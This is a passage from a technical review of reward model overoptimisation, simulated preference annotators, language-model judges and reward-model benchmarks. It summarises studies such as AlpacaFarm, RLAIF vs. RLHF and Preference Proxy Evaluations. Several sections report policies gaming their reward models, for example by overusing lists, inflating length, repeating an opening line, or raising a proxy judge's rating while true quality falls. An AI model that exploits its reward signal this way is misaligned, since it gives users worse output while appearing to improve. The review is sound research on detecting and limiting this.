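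Eisenstein and colleagues also found faults that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In one dialogue dataset, lists appeared in about 8% of both the responses people preferred and those they rejected. After training against an ensemble, the policy used lists in about half of its responses. On the summarisation task, average length doubled. These counts don't depend on any judge, and they show that policies moved well beyond anything in the human data, though not how much people would mind.

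### Human labels with GPT-4 as the judge

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimisation in methods that have no separate reward model. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which learn from the same pairs but use different formulas to adjust the policy. They trained models of three sizes on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven settings for how strongly training discouraged moving away from the starting policy. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

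Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Policies allowed to move furthest from the starting model often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length didn't eliminate the pattern.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well.

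This is better evidence about people than a fully synthetic experiment. The labels came from humans and the judge had no part in producing them, so the rise and fall can't be a by-product of using one model to both label and judge. The position of the peak is less certain, because a different judge could move the point at which training seems to go too far. In the original DPO paper, changing GPT-4's instructions was enough to reverse which of two sets of summaries it rated higher.

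### How much preference data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026. They prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve:

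improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the permitted KL distance, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Intuitively, the limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so at best they show which of those responses is best. The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

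This gives developers a rule for how far to optimise. K should be close to log(pM), since a smaller value wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 more KL distance.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons (M) from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n achieved with each proxy. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so this test strongly supports diminishing returns but can't determine their exact form. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) did fit better than log M.

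They also tested noisy labels by sampling each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. This is more realistic than flipping every label with the same probability, because most of the errors fall on pairs with similar scores. The prediction still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, though log M did marginally better for the smallest proxy.

Aouad and colleagues call their experiment a "real-world annotation setup", but no people took part. They also didn't train any policies, and only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model. They leave policy training and tests with people to future work.

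Diminishing returns probably apply to human labels too, because the proof does not depend on who makes the comparisons. The recommended KL distance is less reliable for human labels, because the theory allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent bias, which more data does not remove. A developer who increases K because the dataset is larger gives the policy more room to exploit that bias.

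### When more accurate judges train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied reward models that give their verdicts as text. An *answer-only* judge immediately names the better response, while a *thinking* judge writes out its reasoning first. They wanted to know which kind is better for training a policy to write short stories.

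Their gold model was also an answer-only judge. It had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the preferred one. It matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The votes came from real people, but they weren't asked to choose between the two stories.

The gold model then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which Raychev and colleagues used to train smaller thinking and answer-only judges. At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs. Each judge then trained a policy with an online version of DPO, in which the policy kept writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare. Every ten steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with others to give the policy an Elo rating.

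Policies trained with the more accurate judges were usually worse. The table shows the gap between the highest policy ratings reached with each kind of judge. Positive numbers favour answer-only judges. The last column converts the gap into the share of comparisons that the answer-only policy is expected to win when scored by the gold model.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo (95% interval) | Implied win rate |
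|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the ratings. Each policy comes from a single training run, so a repeat could give different results.

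Policies trained by thinking judges also deteriorated more, losing 130 points on average between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run, the thinking judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Even among thinking judges, greater accuracy did not guarantee better training. An intermediate version of one judge was less accurate than the final version (79.2% versus 82.3%) but trained a better policy.

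Raychev and colleagues do not attribute the result to the reasoning itself, because the thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges with supervised learning. Either the reasoning or the training method could explain the result.

The gold model may also have favoured the answer-only judges because it resembled them. All the judges came from the Qwen3 family, but only the answer-only ones shared the gold model's format and type of training. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original model's preferences on unfamiliar stories. If the gold model and the answer-only judges revert in the same way, the judges' apparent advantage could partly reflect those shared preferences. They propose comparing the gold model with its original version on early and late stories from the same policy, but have not yet done so.

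In a small check, a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best policies from two of the settings on 40 prompts each. The answer-only policies won 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges used to train them had 4 billion parameters, and 25 of 40 when those judges had 14 billion. Overall, they won 42 of 80, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%, so the check doesn't establish which kind of policy is better.

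This result does cast doubt on the size of the advantage. Based on the gold ratings for these two settings, the answer-only policies should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons. Part of the shortfall could come from choosing each policy at its highest gold rating, since high scores are partly luck, and part from giving the second judge different instructions. But the answer-only policies had little or no advantage under a judge fairly similar to the gold model, so it would be unwise to assume that human readers would favor them as the gold model did.

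The study gives developers working with human preferences good reason to test a judge by training a policy with it, since the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may not predict how well it works in training. It is weak evidence that training with answer-only judges produces stories people prefer.

The gold ratings also did not reveal repetition across the policies' stories. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but the gold model compared only two at a time. A human rater who compared single pairs could easily miss it too.

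## Do language-model annotators rank training methods as people do?

Many experiments use prompted language models, rather than a gold reward model, in place of human annotators. AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al., 2023) is still the most direct test of this practice. It trained models with several methods on simulated labels and had simulated annotators judge the results, then repeated the process with crowdworkers providing both the labels and the judgments. The two rankings of methods were almost identical, but the test covered only a few methods and one small base model.

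### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Every method started from the same model, LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example instructions and answers. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and an annotator picked the better one.

Of the 13 simulated annotators in the pool, five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the examples they contained. One GPT-4 prompt asked for a preference for long answers, and another for short ones. Dubois and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with coin flips, which reversed a quarter of the labels because half of the flips agreed with the pool anyway. This also halved the price, from $12 to $6 per 1,000 labels. Crowdworkers cost about $300 per 1,000 labels, or $3,000 for the training labels plus $242 for each model they evaluated on 805 test instructions.

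The 16 crowdworkers whom Dubois and colleagues chose from 34 candidates had all agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions. The researchers later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Dropping that worker was reasonable, but it may have brought the human labels slightly closer to the simulated ones.

Without the coin flips, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and another crowdworker agreed with that vote on 66%. Both groups also favored longer answers, which the crowdworkers chose 62% of the time and the pool 64%. When only one answer contained a list, the crowdworkers chose it 69% of the time and the pool 63%. Singhal and colleagues found that policies trained on length alone did well with AlpacaFarm's annotators. Since the crowdworkers liked long answers almost as much,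 those policies might have done well with them too.

The pool also favoured the answer shown first and answers from the model doing the judging, biases that people may not share. Dubois and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and trained all their methods on the same data, so neither bias should have helped one method much more than another.

### What the correlation of 0.98 rests on

The table shows how often each system's answers beat Davinci003's. For methods that learned from preference labels, the first figure is for a policy trained on simulated labels and the second is for a policy trained on crowdworkers' labels. For the other systems, both figures are for the same model. Expert iteration fine-tunes a model on the answers selected by best-of-n sampling, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair.

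| System | Learned from the preference labels? | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | No | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | Yes | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | Yes | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Yes | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | No | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (starting model) | No | 36.7% | 44.3% |
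| Binary FeedME | Yes | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | No | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B before fine-tuning | No | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Dubois and colleagues compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The two rankings of these ten systems differ only by swaps between two pairs of neighbours. Four systems therefore move by one rank each, which gives Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/990 ≈ 0.98, matching the published figure.

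Four of the ten are existing models that the team did not train. As expected, people and simulators both put GPT-4 first and the raw LLaMA model last, and such easy comparisons raise the correlation. Without these four models, the two rankings of the remaining six differ by one swapped pair, so ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Dubois and colleagues also report this figure, though their main text gives 0.98.

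The remaining swap is between the two models fine-tuned on examples, neither of which learned from preferences. Only four methods did, and people and the simulator ranked them in the same order. A random order would match only 1 time in 24, so the simulator carries some information about the human ranking. But four methods are too few to show that it is reliable. They form six pairs, and a simulator that got each pair wrong a third of the time, independently, would still get all six right about 9% of the time.

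Some important comparisons were also close or missing. The simulated annotators put PPO ahead of best-of-1024 by 1.8 points, about the standard error of each score. They rated PPO and DPO equal, but crowdworkers never judged DPO. The study also left two other methods out of the human evaluation because they had performed poorly during development. This saved money, but it kept the study from finding any method that fails in simulation and works with people.

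The simulation was less accurate about absolute quality. PPO's win rate against Davinci003 was 46.8% in the simulation but 55.1% with crowdworkers, so the two disagreed about which model was better. Davinci003 scores 50% by definition in both evaluations, and including it in the ranking lowers the correlation across all the systems from 0.98 to 0.95.

Training settings did not transfer well either. Dubois and colleagues chose a KL penalty ten times as strong for PPO with human labels as with simulated ones. A developer could reasonably use AlpacaFarm to shortlist methods, but would then need human labels to tune them.

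All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model answering simple, single-turn instructions. Dubois and colleagues did not expect this to matter much, but Shao and colleagues later found that the same reward could help one family of models and harm another, so a ranking of methods on one base model needs to be checked on others.

### Why AlpacaFarm added noise

A simulated annotator that agrees with people more often may not reproduce what happens in training. Dubois and colleagues compared crowdworkers, the noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt with fixed answers, which agreed with people more often than the noisy pool did. Each source of training labels also judged the resulting policies, but the pool did so without its random noise.

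With labels from crowdworkers or the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels, PPO did better than best-of-1024, and drawing 1,024 responses per prompt brought no visible gain over 16 (50.7% against 51%). A researcher relying on the single GPT-4 prompt would therefore have picked the wrong method and optimised for too long.

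The three sources differed in consistency. A crowdworker's choice differed from the majority vote of other crowdworkers 35% of the time. The equivalent rate was 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues think that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the policy more errors to exploit.

Further tests support this explanation and show that randomly flipping labels mattered more than varying the annotators. The fall disappeared when the researchers stopped flipping labels from the pool of 13 annotators, and it appeared when they flipped some of the single GPT-4 prompt's labels.

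But Dubois and colleagues had in effect tuned the simulator to show the fall, so its match with the human data was not a successful prediction. They tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation.

The steady rise with GPT-4 may also have come partly from GPT-4 judging policies trained on its own labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that such scores can mislead. Policies trained with small, 1.7-billion-parameter judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges. But a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same policies lower scores as training went on, especially when the small judge did not reason before answering. Dubois and colleagues did not report human ratings of the GPT-4-trained policies at successive stages, so people's ratings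 might have fallen while GPT-4's rose.

### Why a faithful simulator can be a poor teacher

The noisy pool was the better guide to how training methods behave, but it produced a worse chatbot. Crowdworkers compared answers from PPO policies trained on each kind of label with Davinci003's:

| Training labels | Win rate, crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy pool | 43% |
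| None (starting model) | 44% |

People rated the policy trained on the noisy pool no better than the starting model, even though PPO had gained ten points according to the simulated annotators. The ranking test could not reveal this, because it used crowdworkers only to judge policies trained on crowdworkers' labels. It tested whether a method that does well in simulation also does well when people supply the labels, not whether people like the policy trained in simulation.

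Part of the reason is that deliberate mistakes make each label less informative. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random halves the margin by which they favour the better answer. For two answers of similar quality, measuring a margin half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. By this rough estimate, 10,000 noisy labels are as informative as about 2,500 clean ones.

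Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the crowdworkers' labels were also inconsistent yet trained the best policy. Their labels varied around the preferences that the policy would later have to satisfy. GPT-4's labels were consistent but reflected somewhat different preferences. The noisy pool's preferences also differed from people's, and its labels were even less consistent than the crowdworkers'.

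With simulated labels, PPO's answers grew from an average of 638 characters after 20 training steps to 863 after 80, but with human labels they shrank from 683 after 40 steps to 496 after 200. The weaker KL penalty in simulation may explain some of this difference.

Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend using a noisy simulator to compare methods and a single consistent annotator to train a model that people will use. Choosing the amount and kind of noise is a separate problem.

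### People compare AI labels with human labels

AlpacaFarm's results of 50% and 55% suggest that training on AI labels works slightly worse than training on human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison, found no such gap. It took a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained policies with either existing human labels or labels from a large version of the same model. Human evaluators then ranked the policies' responses.

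| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels beat the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, evaluators marked each response as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. The AI-trained policy did clearly better on this measure, but a policy can be harmless by saying very little, so the result does not show that people would prefer the AI-trained policy overall.

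Lee and colleagues focused more on label quality than on realistic noise. They asked the labelling model to explain its reasoning, showed it each pair in both orders, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried a version without a separate reward model, in which the language model scored each response during training. Evaluators preferred this version's summaries to those of the starting model 74% of the time, even though a smaller model did the scoring.

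The source of the human labels may partly explain why the two studies disagree. In AlpacaFarm, the same small group of crowdworkers apparently supplied the labels and judged the finished policies, so training on their labels fitted a policy to its judges' particular tastes. Lee and colleagues took human labels from older public datasets and used separate evaluations, which gave human labels less of this advantage. The tasks and models also differed, and the five-point gap in AlpacaFarm is only about twice its standard error.

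Length is a possible problem in both studies, because preference training made answers longer. Lee and colleagues found that both kinds of policy still beat the starting model after they corrected for length. But they also tried a fourth dataset, on which neither kind improved meaningfully after this correction, and left it out of their main comparison. Their results are therefore strongest for tasks on which training with human feedback is already known to work.

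AI labels may also be less accurate for other kinds of request. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that they matched manual labels 78% of the time on open questions but had "notable deficiencies" in some other categories. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, still cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

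These comparisons, like Metcalf and colleagues' test with simulated walkers, vary the labels but not the training method, so they can't show that the method that works best with AI labels also works best with human labels.

### Do newer judges reward style over substance?

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators and crowdworkers both favored longer answers, which partly explains why the crowdworkers, surprisingly, preferred the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy to ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they suspect that this is why it lost. On AlpacaEval, which used a slightly different simulated annotator and no such limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% instead of 61%.

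People still preferred longer responses in 2025. In *PRISM-X*, where 530 people compared four models that year, each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After full conversations, length had a similar influence on people's rankings and on those GPT-4o produced when simulating the same people. When people and the model simulating them share a bias like this, the simulation can predict the human ranking correctly even if the winning method mainly makes responses longer.

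A bias that is much stronger in the simulator than in people is a more serious problem for a ranking. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) changed one model's answers in several ways and measured how much the model's score fell on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with a language-model judge.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
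| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised sarcasm seven times as heavily as a factual error, which probably doesn't match most users' priorities. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the whole answer was rewritten in an "obnoxious and irritating tone" to make it sarcastic, while only one fact was changed to make it wrong. No people judged the altered answers, so it isn't clear how much their penalties would have differed from the judge's.

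Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models' scores on several benchmarks. Scores from human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 and 0.65 with two benchmarks that have known answers, while scores from Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a language-model judge, correlated at only 0.40 and 0.51. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern suggests that human votes reflect correctness imperfectly and the language-model judge's scores reflect it less well. In July 2026, Arena (2026), which runs the voting site, introduced a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as human preference.

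Language models and people may also disagree about formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five language models chose between answers with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Four of the models chose markdown almost every time on the same 30 pairs, while one of the people chose it 63% of the time. The study is very small, but its result points in the opposite direction from AlpacaFarm, where the model annotators favored lists slightly less than crowdworkers did. The results of a style check on one set of judges may therefore not hold for later ones.

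Like other biases, a style bias is most likely to distort a ranking when the training methods change style by different amounts. Experimenters can check for this by measuring the length and formatting of each trained policy's outputs, as Dubois and colleagues did for length.

### Rankings of newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of AlpacaFarm's full test on models from 2025 or 2026. The test uses several methods to train models on simulated labels and on human labels, then has simulated annotators judge the first group and people judge the second. Newer studies test only parts of this process, and most compare finished systems.

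High correlations with human rankings are common for finished systems. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, built a benchmark that scores models partly on how well they judge other models' answers. Its ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation for AlpacaFarm's six trained models was the same, but a benchmark can reach that figure largely by separating strong models from weak ones. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that language-model judges matched the human ranking less well when the systems were close in quality, as they often are when different training methods are applied to the same base model.

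More capable judges don't necessarily agree more with people. In Han and Kim's study of nine systems, the large models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had a Kendall's τ of 0.67 with the human ranking, compared with 0.89 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models ordered four more of the 36 pairs differently from people. They may have been better judges of quality than the voters, but the smaller model was better at predicting human preferences. A majority vote of all five judges reached only 0.78, below the two best single judges.

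How well language-model judges agree with people also depends on the subject. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports rank correlations between such judges and human panels of typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models. The paper recommends against using these judges to select or rank models.

Rankings are also unreliable when one of the competitors resembles the judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, found that certain "oracle" systems ranked above those built on language models when people judged them, but below all of them when language models did. Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. This bias is a particular risk in experiments comparing AI feedback with human feedback if the same model supplies the AI labels and judges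 the finished policies.

Two 2026 studies do compare training methods, and their results are more encouraging. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* trained models on labels predicted from a language model's internal activations. A small human evaluation agreed with a language-model judge on which model was better in all six comparisons. Many of these comparisons were easy because the competing model had been trained on random labels.

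*PRISM-X* comes closer to AlpacaFarm's design. It compared four systems: a base model, a version given personal information in its prompt, and two versions fine-tuned on human preferences, one of them personalised. When GPT-4o played each participant and held its own conversations with the systems, it ranked all four in the same order as people did. When it judged the participants' real conversations instead, it swapped the top two, which were close in the human ranking. Both fine-tuned versions were trained on real people's preferences, so the study tests simulated judging but not simulated training labels.

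Nobody has repeated the full test, and cost alone does not explain why. Methods that learn from the same pairs can share one set of 10,000 human labels, so at AlpacaFarm's prices, the labels and human evaluations for ten methods on one base model would cost about $5,400. Skilled annotators for today's models would charge more.

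## Do reward-model benchmarks predict what people prefer after training?

The full test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people what they think of the result. This costs too much to do for every candidate, so developers often choose reward models by their benchmark scores. These scores work well for identifying very poor reward models but are much less useful for choosing among good ones. Only one of the four studies compared below relied on people for the final evaluation.

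### How the benchmarks work

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts, each with at least two responses, one of which is known to be better. The reward model scores every response, and its *accuracy* is the share of prompts for which the better response gets the highest score. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

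The hard part of building a reward-model benchmark is making sure that one response really is better than the others. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a more difficult successor to *RewardBench* with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good response and three bad ones. They had language models write many of the bad responses. To test factual accuracy, for example, they told the models to make subtle errors. To test relevance, they had a language model alter the prompt slightly and used answers to the altered version as the bad responses. If the user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a bad response might describe the bomb's effects on the environment.

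GPT-4o and Claude each labelled which answers were factually accurate, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of cases on which the two models disagreed. This removes labelling mistakes, but probably also some of the hardest cases.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to both methods in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They argue that deliberate errors, whether made by altering a good answer or by changing the prompt, are unnatural, and that a language-model judge brings its own biases. Malik and colleagues' own tests partly support the first objection, since reward models were worse at spotting errors that language models had made unprompted than errors the language models had been asked to make.

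Frick and colleagues built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users and 2,555 prompts from tests of maths, coding and other skills. Each test prompt has 32 responses that a program can mark right or wrong.

Both teams also checked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how good a policy will be after training, as did *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

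| Study | Reward models compared | Final judge of the policies | Correlation between benchmark score and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | People | 0.77 for the best measures |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | A reward model playing the human | 0.75 with best-of-n, 0.64 with PPO |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 with best-of-n, 17 with PPO | Automated benchmarks | 0.87 with best-of-n, weak with PPO |
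| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Automated benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The original model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them, and the response it scored highest became the preferred response. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn position in the reward model's ranking, with the same position used for all nine. The researchers then used DPO to train one copy on each reward model's pairs.

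Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes comparing these policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human votes in PPE, how closely its ranking of the 20 chatbots in that dataset matched the human ranking (Spearman's correlation), and the Arena score of the policy trained with it.

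| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with human ranking | Arena score after training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
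| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine reward models brought no detectable benefit, even though Frick and colleagues had picked popular models with high RewardBench scores. Size was also a poor predictor, as the largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy.

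Accuracy on human votes predicted the final scores better than accuracy on questions with right answers. The best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with them. Giving more weight to the categories in which a reward model did badly, such as maths or coding, raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

These correlations are uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also calculated dozens of correlations, so the highest ones are probably partly due to chance. The figures in the table give a correlation of 0.71 for overall accuracy, which falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. The same developer made both models, and several members of the PPE team helped to build them, so they are hardly independent evidence that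 accuracy matters.

Small differences in accuracy seem to mean little. A rule that always prefers the longer response matches 59.8% of the human votes, beating three of the nine reward models. Yet training with one of those three, OffsetBias, produced the fourth-best policy.

### A good judge of chatbots can be a poor teacher

How accurately a reward model ranked 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained on it. Skywork Gemma 27B's ranking was closest to the human ranking, but the model was the least accurate on individual votes, and the policy trained on it did no better than the starting model.

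The likely reason is that random mistakes mostly cancel out in a ranking, but all of them go into the training data. Frick and colleagues, in a shorter account of the study, suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models. AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators fit this pattern. They ranked training methods well, but people liked a policy trained on their feedback no better than the starting model.

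RewardBench scores did worse still, correlating negatively with the human results. The nine reward models all scored near the top of RewardBench, so the differences between their scores were small and could easily reflect how well each model suited that particular test. A comparison that included bad reward models would probably have produced a positive correlation.

PPE is the best available evidence on what people prefer after training, but it covers only one starting model and one training algorithm, DPO. Both the benchmark votes and the final votes came from Chatbot Arena, so PPE may predict the preferences of other groups less well. DPO, as used here, trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy has little chance to produce new ones that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO, which keeps generating and scoring new responses, may need different qualities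 in a reward model.

### Higher scores stop helping

Malik and colleagues tested PPO, though without human judges. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, and measured the results on nine automated tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on these tasks.

In the table, a "matched" reward model comes from the same model family as the policy and was trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. The best-of-16 and PPO scores come from different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable.

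| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, weak | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark clearly identified the weak reward models, which Malik and colleagues had made by training on reversed preferences. Among the nine strong, matched reward models, however, higher benchmark scores did not visibly lead to better policies. The policy trained with the reward model that scored 49.8 reached 60.2, while the policy trained with the one that scored 68.5 reached 59.8.

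The results may be flat partly because Malik and colleagues reported each policy at its best point in training, across several settings, which hides any later decline from overoptimisation. The nine tasks may also miss differences that people would notice. In *Where and What to Reward?*, policies with nearly the same accuracy on checkable problems got very different scores on open-ended requests.

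### Why the reward model should match the policy

In this experiment, the reward model with the highest benchmark score (72.6) was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy trained with it scored only 54.5 after PPO, barely above its starting score. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty and still found a gap between matched and mismatched reward models.

When this reward model had to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy, it did better than any of the other 16 reward models. Its judgments seem to have become less useful only later, as PPO changed the kinds of responses the policy wrote. A reward model from the policy's own family may cope better with those changes, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

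Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. This could affect how they score a policy from another family, but it does not obviously explain such a large loss.

Whether the reward model needs to match the policy may depend on the training algorithm. In PPE, the InternLM2 7B reward model came from a different family than the Llama policy, yet the policy trained with it ranked third of nine. PPE's DPO training used only responses from the starting model, so the reward model never scored responses from a policy that training had already changed.

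Malik and colleagues therefore recommend that developers using PPO copy the training recipe of the reward model at the top of a leaderboard and apply it to a model from the same family as the policy, rather than simply download the top model.

### Accuracy and policy regret

Two reward models can be equally accurate but do different amounts of damage, because accuracy counts mistakes without considering what a policy could gain from them. Wen and colleagues measured the damage as *policy regret*, the quality lost by training on an imperfect reward instead of the true one. With a gold reward model supplying the true reward, they calculated

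share of possible gain = (P − S) / (G − S)

Here S is the starting policy's true reward, P is its true reward after training on the proxy, and G is its true reward after training directly on the true reward. If these are 2, 5 and 6, training on the proxy achieves 75% of the possible gain, and the regret is the remaining 25%.

In one experiment, ten reward models were trained on data with different shares of labels reversed. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy–true reward pairs. More accurate proxies generally led to lower regret, but regret varied widely among proxies of similar accuracy.

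A simple theory predicts a much tighter relationship. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus random noise, and both follow a bell curve. Let d be the share of a high proxy score that reflects real quality, so that a response scoring 10 points above average is really 10d points better on average. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

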